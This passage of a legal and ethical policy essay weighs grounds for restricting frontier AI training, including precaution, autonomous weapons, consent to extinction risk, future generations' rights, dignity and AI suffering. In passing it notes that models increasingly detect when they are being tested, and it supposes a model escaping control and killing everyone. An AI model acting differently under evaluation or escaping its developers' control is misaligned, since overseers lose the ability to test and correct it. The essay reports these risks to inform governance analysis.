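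Suppose a welfare agency wants to use AI to detect fraud but can't tell whether the system discriminates against immigrants. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, the agency could start using it and wait for complaints. Under the UN office's approach, it should hold off and let human caseworkers continue doing the job. The agency would give up little by waiting and could change its mind when better tests exist, whereas pausing all frontier training would mean giving up far more.

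Precaution is also suited to harms that individual complaints tend to miss. An immigrant whom the system flags has no way of knowing that it flags immigrants twice as often as other people. The office is concerned about such cumulative harms to groups, so it wants states to assess the impact on human rights at every stage of an AI system's life, including development.

The report helps the argument that precaution applies outside environmental law, because it shows a UN body applying precaution to AI. However, its recommendations are not binding, and they are not evidence that states accept such a rule as law. They also do not support a cap on training, because the precaution they recommend concerns deployment.

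### Autonomous weapons

A ban is much harder to agree on when armies want to use AI to kill people. Autonomous weapons use sensor data to choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty and argues that these weapons threaten six rights and principles.

Three of the arguments are mainly about how well the machines work. The right to life allows police to use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine can read subtle behaviour, weigh proportionality or talk someone into surrendering. It also thinks machines would have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones, which threatens free assembly. It thinks they would probably make more mistakes about groups that already suffer discrimination. These are good reasons not to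 use such weapons now, but weaker reasons for a permanent ban, because people have often been wrong about what computers would never be able to do. Human Rights Watch argues that many of its objections would remain even if the technology improved.

The right to a remedy is a somewhat stronger ground for a ban. If a machine kills somebody unlawfully and nobody could have predicted it, a court may have no one to convict. Better accuracy would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is to blame for them. States could partly solve this problem by holding commanders responsible for any weapon they deploy, though it would be hard to convict a commander of murder on that basis.

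Only the argument from human dignity would clearly still apply to a machine that worked perfectly, since the objection is to a machine deciding to kill at all. The last argument, about privacy, concerns how developers build the weapons, and is more relevant to training AI than to killing.

Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious. They point out that the UN Human Rights Committee did not declare all autonomous weapons incompatible with the right to life. But they doubt that machines can judge necessity and proportionality reliably, and they note that human rights law requires a separate assessment of each use of force, which is difficult if programmers made part of the decision months earlier. In their view, these doubts are arguably enough reason for states to refrain from using fully autonomous weapons,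 "at least while such doubts persist". This argument supports a moratorium that could end if better evidence resolved the doubts.

Human rights law lets police kill only in exceptional cases, such as to stop an imminent threat to life, whereas the laws of war are more permissive, so a weapon that may lawfully destroy an enemy tank could be unlawful at a demonstration. Human Rights Watch would ban autonomous weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. A missile defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome could presumably remain legal if people kept enough control over it.

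Gomes Beirão and Wouters worry that police use of autonomous weapons will be overlooked, because diplomats have discussed these weapons mostly under the laws of war, which do not apply to policing. Police in Texas killed someone with a remote-controlled robot in 2016, and San Francisco's police department later proposed a policy that would have allowed such killings in extreme cases. Keeping officers out of danger, a reason to use remote-controlled robots, would also be a reason to buy autonomous ones.

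In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries, a majority, that support a binding treaty. The United States, the strongest military power, has long preferred non-binding rules.

### Whether these bans can reach training

Human Rights Watch wants its proposed treaty to forbid developing autonomous weapons as well as using them. In an earlier report, it found good precedents, including the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, which all prohibit development and production. So concern about harm to people can justify banning development, long before anyone is hurt.

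But the same treaties show why this would be hard for a general-purpose model. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to toxic chemicals and equipment designed for use as weapons, so factories can still use the chemicals for other purposes. A 1995 agreement bans laser weapons that blind people, and surgeons still use lasers on eyes. A company that trains a general model is more like a laser manufacturer than a weapons designer, because most customers will use the model for harmless work.

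#### Collecting the data

The best way around this problem is to argue that training itself violates rights, whatever the model does afterwards. Human Rights Watch makes a version of this argument about AI weapons. It says that building and training them would probably require mass surveillance, which violates privacy because it is neither necessary nor proportionate.

Developers of language models also collect huge amounts of text from the internet, including personal information about people who never agreed to its collection. European data protection law already covers this practice. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators could order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the model itself. In May 2025, however, a court in Cologne, Germany, refused an urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts.

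Even the strongest privacy rules would do little to address concerns about powerful AI, because they restrict the use of personal data rather than a model's capabilities. A company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on licensed books and computer-generated text and raise few privacy issues, while another might break the law by training a small model on stolen medical records. The scraping ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act is also narrow, since it covers photos collected for facial recognition databases but not the same photos collected for an image generator.

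#### The gap for research

A lawyer could also invoke the Council of Europe convention's exception for testing, which brings an unreleased system under the treaty if "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights. This should apply to a company that tests an unfinished hiring program on real applicants, and perhaps to one that gives an experimental agent access to the internet. Calling the training run itself a similar activity is a stretch, because it need not involve anyone outside the company. If a court accepted that argument, the state would have to assess and reduce the risks of the run, but its duty to consider a ban would still concern only "certain uses".

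The treaty can apply to development indirectly. According to the explanatory report, a system that comes out of exempt research must in principle comply once it is available for use, and so must its design and development. A company that plans to release a model therefore has a reason to take care during training. A company that keeps its model for internal research has less reason, although the model may be just as capable. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

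Some human rights advocates want to close this gap. Kriebitz and Corrigan introduce a proposed Munich Convention, which more than 50 experts helped draft. They argue that considering only individual rights and particular AI systems is too narrow, and they would look at the whole supply chain, including data. This would bring more of the development process under human rights law, but it would still mostly find particular abuses, such as exploiting the people who supply the data. It wouldn't provide a reason to stop a large training run that involves no such abuse.

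#### Systems that no safeguard could make acceptable

Some systems could not be made compatible with human rights in any setting. A program that only makes child abuse images has hardly any lawful use, so a government loses almost nothing by banning its development as well as its use. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and its developer can answer most complaints by adding a safeguard or turning away a customer. The EU's ban on sexual images, for example, makes companies fix their image generators but lets them keep selling them afterwards.

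These fixes would not work on a model that its developer couldn't control. Such a model would be dangerous in a hospital as well as in a police station, and a state that took human rights seriously could hardly allow anyone to train it. But someone would first have to show that the model would escape control, using the same disputed evidence as the argument from extinction. If they succeeded, the right to life would be enough to justify banning its training, and it's hard to see what a claim about privacy or equality would add.

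## Consent, future generations, human dignity and AI suffering

Some people want to restrict advanced AI for ethical reasons that international law has not settled. They argue that developers risk other people's lives without their consent, that taking this risk wrongs people not yet born, that some kinds of AI offend human dignity, or that AI systems might suffer. A court is unlikely to stop a training run for any of these reasons today, but states could still write them into a treaty.

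### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is taking a similar gamble with eight billion people and has asked few or none of them.

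As a case for restriction, the argument goes like this:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, unless there is a good enough justification.
2. Companies that build frontier AI impose such a risk on everyone.
3. Hardly anyone has agreed to it, and the benefits do not justify it.
4. Therefore states should stop these companies until people agree or the risk becomes very small.

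The first premise has to hold even when the risk causes no harm, since nobody would be left to complain after an extinction. Suppose Alice loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Bob while he sleeps and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and Bob never finds out. Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that Alice still seems to have violated Bob's rights. Her enjoyment, however great, could not justify what she did, a bystander could have used force to stop her, and the state could punish her.

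The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that Bob lost some autonomy, because risk reduces a person's autonomy even if no injury follows, much as hidden traps limit where someone can safely walk. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, shares the intuition but doubts the explanation, because Bob has all his old options back once the danger has passed. The explanation fits AI better than Bob's case, because if a dangerous model has spread around the world, the risk lasts and nobody can move somewhere safe.

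#### The driving objection

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Driving through a town might kill a resident, and making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. If people had a right against every such risk, they could veto each other's everyday activities.

Smith describes two problems with the obvious solution, which is to set a threshold so that people have a right against large risks only. If Alice first picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, and only one of them contains a bullet, Bob's risk falls to 1 in 600,000, but it would still be wrong for her to pull the trigger. Or suppose a man dumps poison in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Each person's risk may be below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 63%. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition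 and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the driving objection seems to defeat the right unless somebody can justify a particular threshold.

For AI, a rough threshold may be enough. The river poses a small risk to each of many people, but an extinction would kill everyone together, so a 1% chance of extinction is a 1% chance of death for each person. That is about 420 times the yearly risk of dying on Britain's roads. A threshold could therefore permit all ordinary driving and still forbid a training run with a 1% risk of extinction. But it would fail if the real risk were one in a million, because each person's risk from the model would then be lower than their risk from traffic, and the developer could go ahead despite 8,000 expected deaths.

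The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a better answer to the driving objection in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets society override it when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes this test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because each driver who endangers others accepts the same danger from them.

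Frontier AI involves no such exchange of risks, since a teacher in Malawi can't endanger Altman in return. But Hansson also allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so OpenAI could reply that the teacher will get better medicine. This reply is stronger for some people than for others. Someone with terminal cancer might accept a 1% risk of death in return for a likely cure, but a healthy ten-year-old has much less to gain and more to lose. OpenAI would have to show that the bargain is fair to both of them, which is harder than showing that the benefits exceed the harms overall.

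#### Whether public approval would be enough

Medical researchers need consent from each patient. If AI developers needed it from each person on Earth, a single refusal would stop them, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

An American election could not provide consent for everyone at risk, because Americans are only about 4% of them. Even a worldwide vote would leave out more than two billion children. Democracies do impose some risks on people who voted against them, for example by building nuclear power stations, and most of us accept this when the risk is small and those who lost the vote had a fair say. It is much less plausible that 60% of the world could accept a 10% risk of death on behalf of the other 40%. Public approval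 can make a modest risk legitimate, but there still needs to be a limit on how large the risk can be.

Voters would also need to approve a total level of extinction risk across all AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not be reason enough to halt AI development, and calls this figure a "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not within 35 releases, and several companies release models every few months. A treaty based on consent would therefore have to divide the total risk among all developers. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence partly avoids this problem, because it requires scientific agreement on safety as well as public support.

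The consent argument supports a moratorium on any AI development that carries a serious risk of death, but it doesn't support a particular compute cap. A fairly dangerous project would be acceptable under this argument, though not under others, provided the public had knowingly agreed to it.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. Häggström cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If we count them all, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström has come to regard this argument as an impractical detour, since an AI that threatens people alive today is bad enough. Some lawyers, however, have tried to turn the interests of future people into rights.

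The most detailed attempt to apply human rights law to future generations is the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), which a group of legal experts adopted in Maastricht in February 2023. The Principles argue that human rights belong to all members of the human family, that no human rights treaty limits them to people alive now, and that people born later will be members too. They also argue that what governments do today can violate those people's rights, so states must already refrain from conduct that they should foresee will create a substantial risk of such violations.

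The principles apply directly to AI development. Under Principle 17, a state violates the rights of future generations by "developing or using" AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment of human rights. Under Principle 19, a state also violates those rights by failing to regulate, "and where appropriate prohibit", research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to them. Principle 9 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Because that burden grows with the scale and permanence of the threat, a developer of superintelligence would face about the heaviest burden possible.

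No government has adopted the Maastricht Principles. The signatories include current and former members of UN human rights bodies, but they signed as experts. Liebenberg and colleagues describe the text as partly a clarification of existing law and partly a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. Its rule on the burden of proof is clearly a development, since the International Court of Justice has refused to reverse the burden merely because a risk is uncertain. The drafters have since published a commentary of about 250 pages on the text's sources (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*).

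#### Can people who do not exist have rights?

The main objection to rights for future people is that a right needs a holder, and future people don't exist. A good reply is that somebody who hides a bomb under a school and sets the timer for 2150 wrongs the children who die, although none of them is alive yet, because they will have a right to life when the bomb goes off. Liebenberg and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist".

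But their definition works badly for extinction. Suppose a training run might kill everyone in 2040. If it does, the people who would have been born in 2100 will never exist, so they fall outside the definition and have no rights to violate. If it doesn't, they will exist, unharmed by the run. The preamble describes the generations as an "unbroken continuum", and one could argue that humanity as a whole has a right to continue, but the main human rights treaties contain no such right.

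The principles can still protect people who are born before the catastrophe, because they will have a right to life. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a disaster twenty years from now would kill around 2.5 billion people who aren't alive yet. Their deaths make the disaster worse, but a government that would ignore a threat to the eight billion people alive today is unlikely to change its mind because of them.

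The rights of future generations are a more useful ground when humanity survives but lives badly. A government might use AI to build a surveillance system so effective that nobody could ever remove that government from power. Its future victims would have ordinary rights to privacy and free expression. A man can surely complain about torture under a dictatorship even if his parents met in one of its prisons. The same reasoning answers a philosopher who might object that these victims owe their existence to the AI policy they complain about, because a different policy would have changed which couples met.

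The interests of future generations are also an unusually good reason to accept delay. A sick person may die because of a ten-year moratorium, but somebody born in 2100 will get the same medicine either way. The argument therefore supports requiring developers to prove safety, however long that takes, before they take an irreversible step. Principle 7 limits this by forbidding restrictions that impair or nullify the rights of people alive now, so a government could not ignore the sick person's rights.

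### Human dignity and the cloning precedent

The argument from dignity is that some acts are wrong because they treat a human being as a mere object, and that the law should forbid them even if everyone involved agrees and nobody gets hurt. Critics of autonomous weapons make this argument when they object to a machine deciding to kill someone, however accurate the machine is. Human cloning is the best example of governments citing dignity to ban a technology before anyone could make it work.

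Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. That November, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 11 forbids practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning (creating a cloned baby). The declaration isn't binding, but the Council of Europe opened a binding protocol for signature in January 1998. It prohibits "any intervention seeking to create" a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. The protocol took effect in 2001, and about two dozen countries have ratified it.

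The European protocol shows that a dignity-based ban can be binding and apply at the development stage, since a scientist breaks it by trying to make a clone. The protocol has no clause that would lift the ban if cloning became safe.

#### Why the UN talks split

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Every UN member opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain stem cells for research without producing a baby. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban both kinds because therapeutic cloning destroys embryos, while Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to leave therapeutic cloning to each country. Supporters of a total ban always had more votes but never a broad consensus, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005).

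In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning. A year later it gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration. In February 2005 it approved a text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, and only 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

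The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. South Africa called the wording deliberately ambiguous, according to a United Nations (2005) summary of the debate. Costa Rica could read it as a total ban, while Britain voted against it and said it would not affect British support for stem cell research. China, India, Japan and South Korea also voted no. So did Norway, which prohibited both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but objected that the text lacked consensus. Singapore complained that an initiative everyone had once supported had been "hijacked".

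#### What dignity could forbid in AI

Critics say that dignity is too vague to settle anything, and the cloning debate is good evidence for this, since delegates could not use the concept to decide between opposing positions. Nigeria called human cloning "a direct assault on human dignity". South Korea replied, in effect, that therapeutic cloning would reaffirm dignity by relieving pain.

Defenders can rightly answer that people may disagree about hard cases and still agree about clear ones, as all these governments did about cloned babies. But dignity wasn't their only reason for agreeing. India also doubted that reproductive cloning was safe or useful, and France mentioned the threat of dangerous experiments. We don't know whether the governments would still have agreed if cloning had been as safe as ordinary fertility treatment, so the precedent doesn't show that dignity alone could support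 a worldwide AI ban.

An AI treaty based on dignity would need to prohibit something that nearly everyone rejects, as they rejected cloning babies. One possibility is building AI to succeed humanity. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who thinks people should not fear "the inevitable succession from humans to AI". States could prohibit developing AI for that purpose, much as the cloning protocol prohibits interventions "seeking" to create a clone, but a company could evade the ban by claiming a different purpose. Dignity would also not support a compute cap, because using 10²⁴ operations does not in itself treat anyone as an object.

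Governments agreed on banning the worst use of cloning but failed to agree on a binding treaty because some of them insisted on also banning a disputed use. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could fail in the same way if they tried to add every objectionable use of AI to it.

### AI suffering

While the other arguments aim to protect people, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to protect AI systems, which might one day be conscious and suffer. His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or "knowingly risks" it. States could lift the ban earlier or extend it as they learned more. He had already proposed a moratorium in *Should we fear* (2018), where he also urged politicians not to confuse artificial intelligence with artificial consciousness.

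Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious AI might cause such an increase, and it might be irreversible, because people could copy a suffering system as easily as any other software. Nobody can calculate the risk, since there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering. Metzinger concludes that it is unethical to take the risk until we understand both far better. If there were a 1% chance that a model could suffer, and a company ran a million copies in bad conditions, the expected number of sufferers would be 10,000.

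It is hard to say how plausible AI suffering is. Butlin and Lappas point out that several leading theories link consciousness to kinds of information processing that engineers could probably build into AI. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that successors of language models had a 25% or greater chance of being conscious within a decade. Other researchers think that consciousness depends on living cells, in which case no present kind of computer could suffer. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument for a moratorium as unsound and based on a category error.

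#### The case against a moratorium

Butlin and Lappas take the danger seriously but oppose the moratorium. They argue that research on consciousness could show developers how to avoid creating it, or how to test for it. Engineers might also create it by accident, they say, while trying to make AI more capable. For instance, a model design called the Perceiver unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", which one major theory associates with consciousness. They instead propose voluntary principles under which laboratories would build possibly conscious systems only to learn how to protect them, proceed gradually, and usually pause if they thought they had made one by mistake. Lappas works partly for Conscium, a company that studies machine consciousness and would have a lot to lose from a moratorium.

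Their point about research is convincing. Metzinger partly concedes it when he asks for more study of suffering but admits that this study might produce the first suffering machine. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which researchers may have to run harmful tests on a system before they can learn that it needed protection.

The point about accidents is weaker, because Metzinger's ban also covers ordinary AI research that knowingly risks creating consciousness. The problem with the word "knowingly" is that it would punish developers who admit doubt. Anthropic has written of its model that "we are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A lawyer could use this sentence to argue that Anthropic knowingly takes the risk. Suleyman (2026), who quotes the sentence in *A warning about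 ‘model welfare’*, flatly denies that AI is conscious. A company that trained a similar model and shared this view might escape the ban. States could avoid this by asking what a well-informed observer would think, as the International Law Commission does for physical risks, but such observers disagree about consciousness even more than about extinction. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, think tests alone will never end the dispute, because somebody always has to interpret the results.

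#### An agreement on unconscious AI

People who disagree about AI suffering may still want the same rule. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, fears that AI trained to think it has rights would be impossible to control, and wants AI to remain "internally hollow". In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre also oppose rights for AI and think current systems are probably not conscious. They recommend "qualiaphobic" designs, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) adds Metzinger's reason, that unconscious AI can't suffer. It calls for an agreement across the field because many companies will never admit that their models might be conscious.

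Such a rule would restrict AI systems by design rather than by size or use. It might forbid even a small program that nobody would think dangerous, since Metzinger notes that a system of low intelligence could still suffer intensely. States would first have to agree on which designs carry no risk of consciousness, but the answer differs with each theory of consciousness. If only living things can be conscious, the rule would not restrict any chip-based model.

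### If AI were safe for people

If developers proved that a superintelligence would never kill or injure anyone, the consent argument would lose its main premise, because there would be no risk of death to consent to. Häggström points out that even a successful superintelligence would probably disrupt every part of the labour market, so people could still demand a vote on it. That demand is reasonable, but people could make it about any very large economic change, and few countries have banned a technology until voters approved the job losses it would cause.

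The developers would also have met most of the burden of proof under the Maastricht Principles, but not all of it if the system was going to govern people permanently, however gently, because future generations also have a right to self-determination.

An objection based on dignity would still apply if the machine made no mistakes, because it holds that it is degrading for a machine to decide who dies or to replace human beings as the rulers of the Earth. A government that accepted this objection would have no date or test for ending its ban, and could lift it only by changing its mind about what dignity requires.

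Metzinger's ban would run until 2050 by default, but states could lift it sooner or extend it, depending on what they learned about artificial suffering. Proof that AI was safe for people would therefore be no reason to end the ban early. Such proof might even make AI suffering worse, since companies would sell more copies of a system that everyone trusted. The ban would not cover an unconscious superintelligence, even one likely to kill everybody.

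## How wide a restriction each ground can justify

Restricting AI also limits people's rights. A student may have to drop a research project, engineers may have to let inspectors read their messages, and a country that missed the first wave of AI may lose its chance to catch up. Human rights law allows such limits only if they pass the proportionality test. A government can usually justify wider and earlier limits to prevent extinction than to stop discrimination, but it is also harder to say where those wider limits should end.

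### The rights that a restriction limits

AI restrictions most directly affect the right to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In its *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets this as a right to take part in science as well as to use its products, and says that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment isn't binding.

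In 2001, China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects the right to science. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression, but China has only signed it. As treaty law, the right to science therefore binds China and the right to free expression binds the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention a right to science, according to Boggio and Romano, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint". The UN covenants have no separate article on academic freedom. Besson (2026), in *The International Law of Academic Freedom*, quotes a UN expert who derives it from articles on education, science and expression, and who notes an emerging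 call for a separate right.

The right to science offers little support to a company that wants to train a huge model. The UN committee uses a definition of science that includes sharing findings and letting other scientists check them, and a secret commercial training run looks more like building a product. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that academics can't afford to check what companies claim about frontier models, but it does not argue for a general right to unlimited computing. University researchers would have a stronger complaint. MIRI notes that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, is about what a well-funded university lab has.

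Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects scientific papers and probably some software. In the 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a defence item, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program. American courts ruled for Bernstein because researchers use source code to explain ideas to one another, though the appeals court didn't extend this to code that only machines read. The case does not bind later courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) infers from it and similar cases that the US Constitution probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

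Restrictions can also invade privacy, which Article 17 of the same covenant protects against arbitrary interference. Counting chips in a data centre hardly affects anyone's private life, but checking research would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that governments might use, including lie detectors, monitoring software on work devices, and secure offices where researchers can't bring their phones. Governments might have to watch tens of thousands of people.

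Poorer states can also claim a right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against, though the declaration isn't binding. The UN committee also warns that advising poor states to stick to applied science widens the gap between countries. MIRI's draft would come close to this, since it permits research on narrow applications and restricts research on general methods. A Kenyan university that raised a few million dollars could not lawfully train a model above the cap, while American companies could keep selling larger models they had trained before the treaty.

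*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* suggests several ways to share the benefits of AI, including free access to services and the open release of models. Free access would address much of the poorer states' complaint, but open release would conflict with the catastrophic-risk ground because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

### The proportionality test step by step

The wording varies between treaties, but in practice a government has to show that:

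1. a clear law sets out the restriction
2. the restriction has a legitimate aim
3. it would help to achieve that aim
4. no milder measure would achieve it
5. the benefits outweigh the burden on people's rights

The government has to prove all this, and even if it does, it may not destroy the core of the right. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights speaks of a "strict burden of justification" for limits on the content of research.

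#### A clear law

General Comment 34, a 2011 United Nations guide to Article 19, requires a law to be precise enough for people to know what it forbids and not to give officials unlimited discretion. A catastrophic-risk treaty can be precise by setting a numerical threshold for training compute. A developer can work out whether a training run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP more easily than an advertiser can judge whether a manipulative message is likely to cause "significant harm", which is part of the test for one of the EU's bans.

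MIRI's limits on research are much less clear. A graduate student often can't tell in advance whether an idea will "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could publish a list of forbidden topics, but the list might show people which ideas to pursue.

#### A legitimate aim

Preventing discrimination and preventing extinction are both legitimate aims, but staying ahead of a rival is a more doubtful one. Article 19 lets governments limit expression for national security. Article 4 of the economic and social covenant lets them limit the right to science only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", and its drafters deliberately left out national security.

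Governments often restrict research for both safety and competitive advantage. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would also make the United States more competitive. *A Duty to Protect from Science?* describes how the United States, Britain and their allies have committed to fighting the theft of research by China, and suggests that research-security rules are hard to reconcile with a right to science for all humanity. A treaty that bound both the United States and China would make it easier to believe that safety was the real aim.

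#### A measure that would help

A city that stops scanning faces at demonstrations protects its protesters whatever other cities do. But if Britain alone caps AI training, Britons gain little protection from extinction, because a model trained in California or Beijing could still kill them. A catastrophic-risk restriction therefore becomes easier to justify as more states join it, so the same British law might fail the proportionality test on its own but pass it as part of a treaty.

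#### No milder measure

A milder alternative counts against a restriction only if it is "reasonably capable" of achieving the same aim. Suppose a licensing system would stop 95% of dangerous models and a ban would stop 99%. If the danger is discrimination, licensing is probably enough, because courts can compensate the people harmed by the remaining models. If the danger is that any of ten models would escape control and kill everyone, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40% with licensing and 10% with a ban. Nobody could compensate the victims, so a court would have a good reason to find that licensing doesn't achieve the aim.

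This is the main reason the catastrophic-risk ground supports wider and earlier measures. But the calculation holds only if the models are dangerous, which the government also has to show.

#### Benefits that outweigh the burden

Someone who brings a discrimination case can usually name the victims and describe what happened to them, while a government that fears a catastrophe has to rely on the size of a harm that has never happened. Courts have sometimes given governments wide discretion when the facts were uncertain. In July 2020 Belgium banned non-essential travel to countries with a red Covid-19 rating, including Sweden. Nordic Info, a travel agency, cancelled its Swedish trips and sued for its losses. In 2023 the EU's top court held that EU law allowed such bans under certain conditions, and accepted that a government may act before scientists are sure about a risk to health.

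The comparison with AI is only partly helpful. The pandemic was already killing people, new infection figures came out every day, and Belgium took Sweden off its red list within days. A government that restricts AI research might wait years for comparable evidence. Barroso (2023), in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, proposes additional checks on public authorities that restrict rights when the facts are uncertain, and these checks seem clearly applicable to AI restrictions.

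Restrictions on speech face a stricter rule. Under General Comment 34, a government must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The UN committee applies precaution more broadly to uses of science than to research itself. So governments have the most room to restrict uses, which rights-based bans already cover, and the least room to restrict research, which would be restricted mainly on the ground of catastrophic risk.

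### Five cases

The table applies both grounds to five cases. The human-rights ground includes the right to life, so it sometimes applies before anyone uses a model.

| Case | Human-rights ground | Catastrophic-risk ground | Less restrictive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large general training run | Partly. The right to life supports tests and a licence before training, and other rights apply at use | Yes, before training | Outside tests during training, with a power to pause the run |
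| Small face-recognition model for mass surveillance | Yes, at use, and earlier if the system has no lawful purpose | No | A judge's approval for each search |
| Small biology model that could help design pathogens | Yes, through the rights to life and health, mainly at release | Yes, from training onward | Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data, or admitting only vetted users |
| Published paper on cheaper training | Hardly. The link to any victim is remote, and the author has a right to publish | Yes, before publication, but a ban on ordinary papers would probably be disproportionate | Voluntary delay, or leaving out key details |
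| AI agents doing AI research without a large training run | Weakly, through the right to life | Yes, while the agents run | Limits on large-scale automated research only |

For the large training run, how wide a restriction is justified depends on how well tests work. If outside testers could reliably recognise a dangerous model during training, a licence with a power to pause would protect people about as well as a ban, so a ban would be disproportionate under either ground. But Scher points out that evaluators can't yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If tests remain this weak, a government has a much better argument that only a cap would protect people adequately.

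The catastrophic-risk ground provides almost no basis for restricting the face-recognition model. A lawyer could argue that a surveillance state might last forever and so destroy humanity's potential, but that danger would come from the whole state, of which the model would be a small, replaceable part.

Both grounds could justify restricting the biology model, but a cap on computing might not reach it. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission, and it permits several kinds of research, including drug discovery. Those permissions make sense in a treaty against superintelligence, but a program that designs medicines may also be able to design pathogens.

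States could set a lower compute threshold for biological models. The revoked US executive order had a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A small model could still fall below that, so a rule about training data would probably work better. Developers could leave out data on viruses that infect people, and vaccine researchers who need that data could apply for access.

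#### The paper on cheaper training

If methods become three times as efficient each year and a hundred papers contribute equally to that gain, each paper brings the danger forward by less than four days. It would be hard to call that a direct and immediate connection to a catastrophe. A few papers matter far more, such as the one that introduced the transformer, which may have been worth nearly two years of progress. But reviewers might not recognise such a paper before publication. Scher cites research finding that several of the most important advances have different benefits in large training runs than in small experiments.

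Nuclear fission research provides at least one good example of a result worth withholding. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues began keeping fission results out of journals, as Mark and Scher recount. One was a measurement suggesting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it for key experiments.

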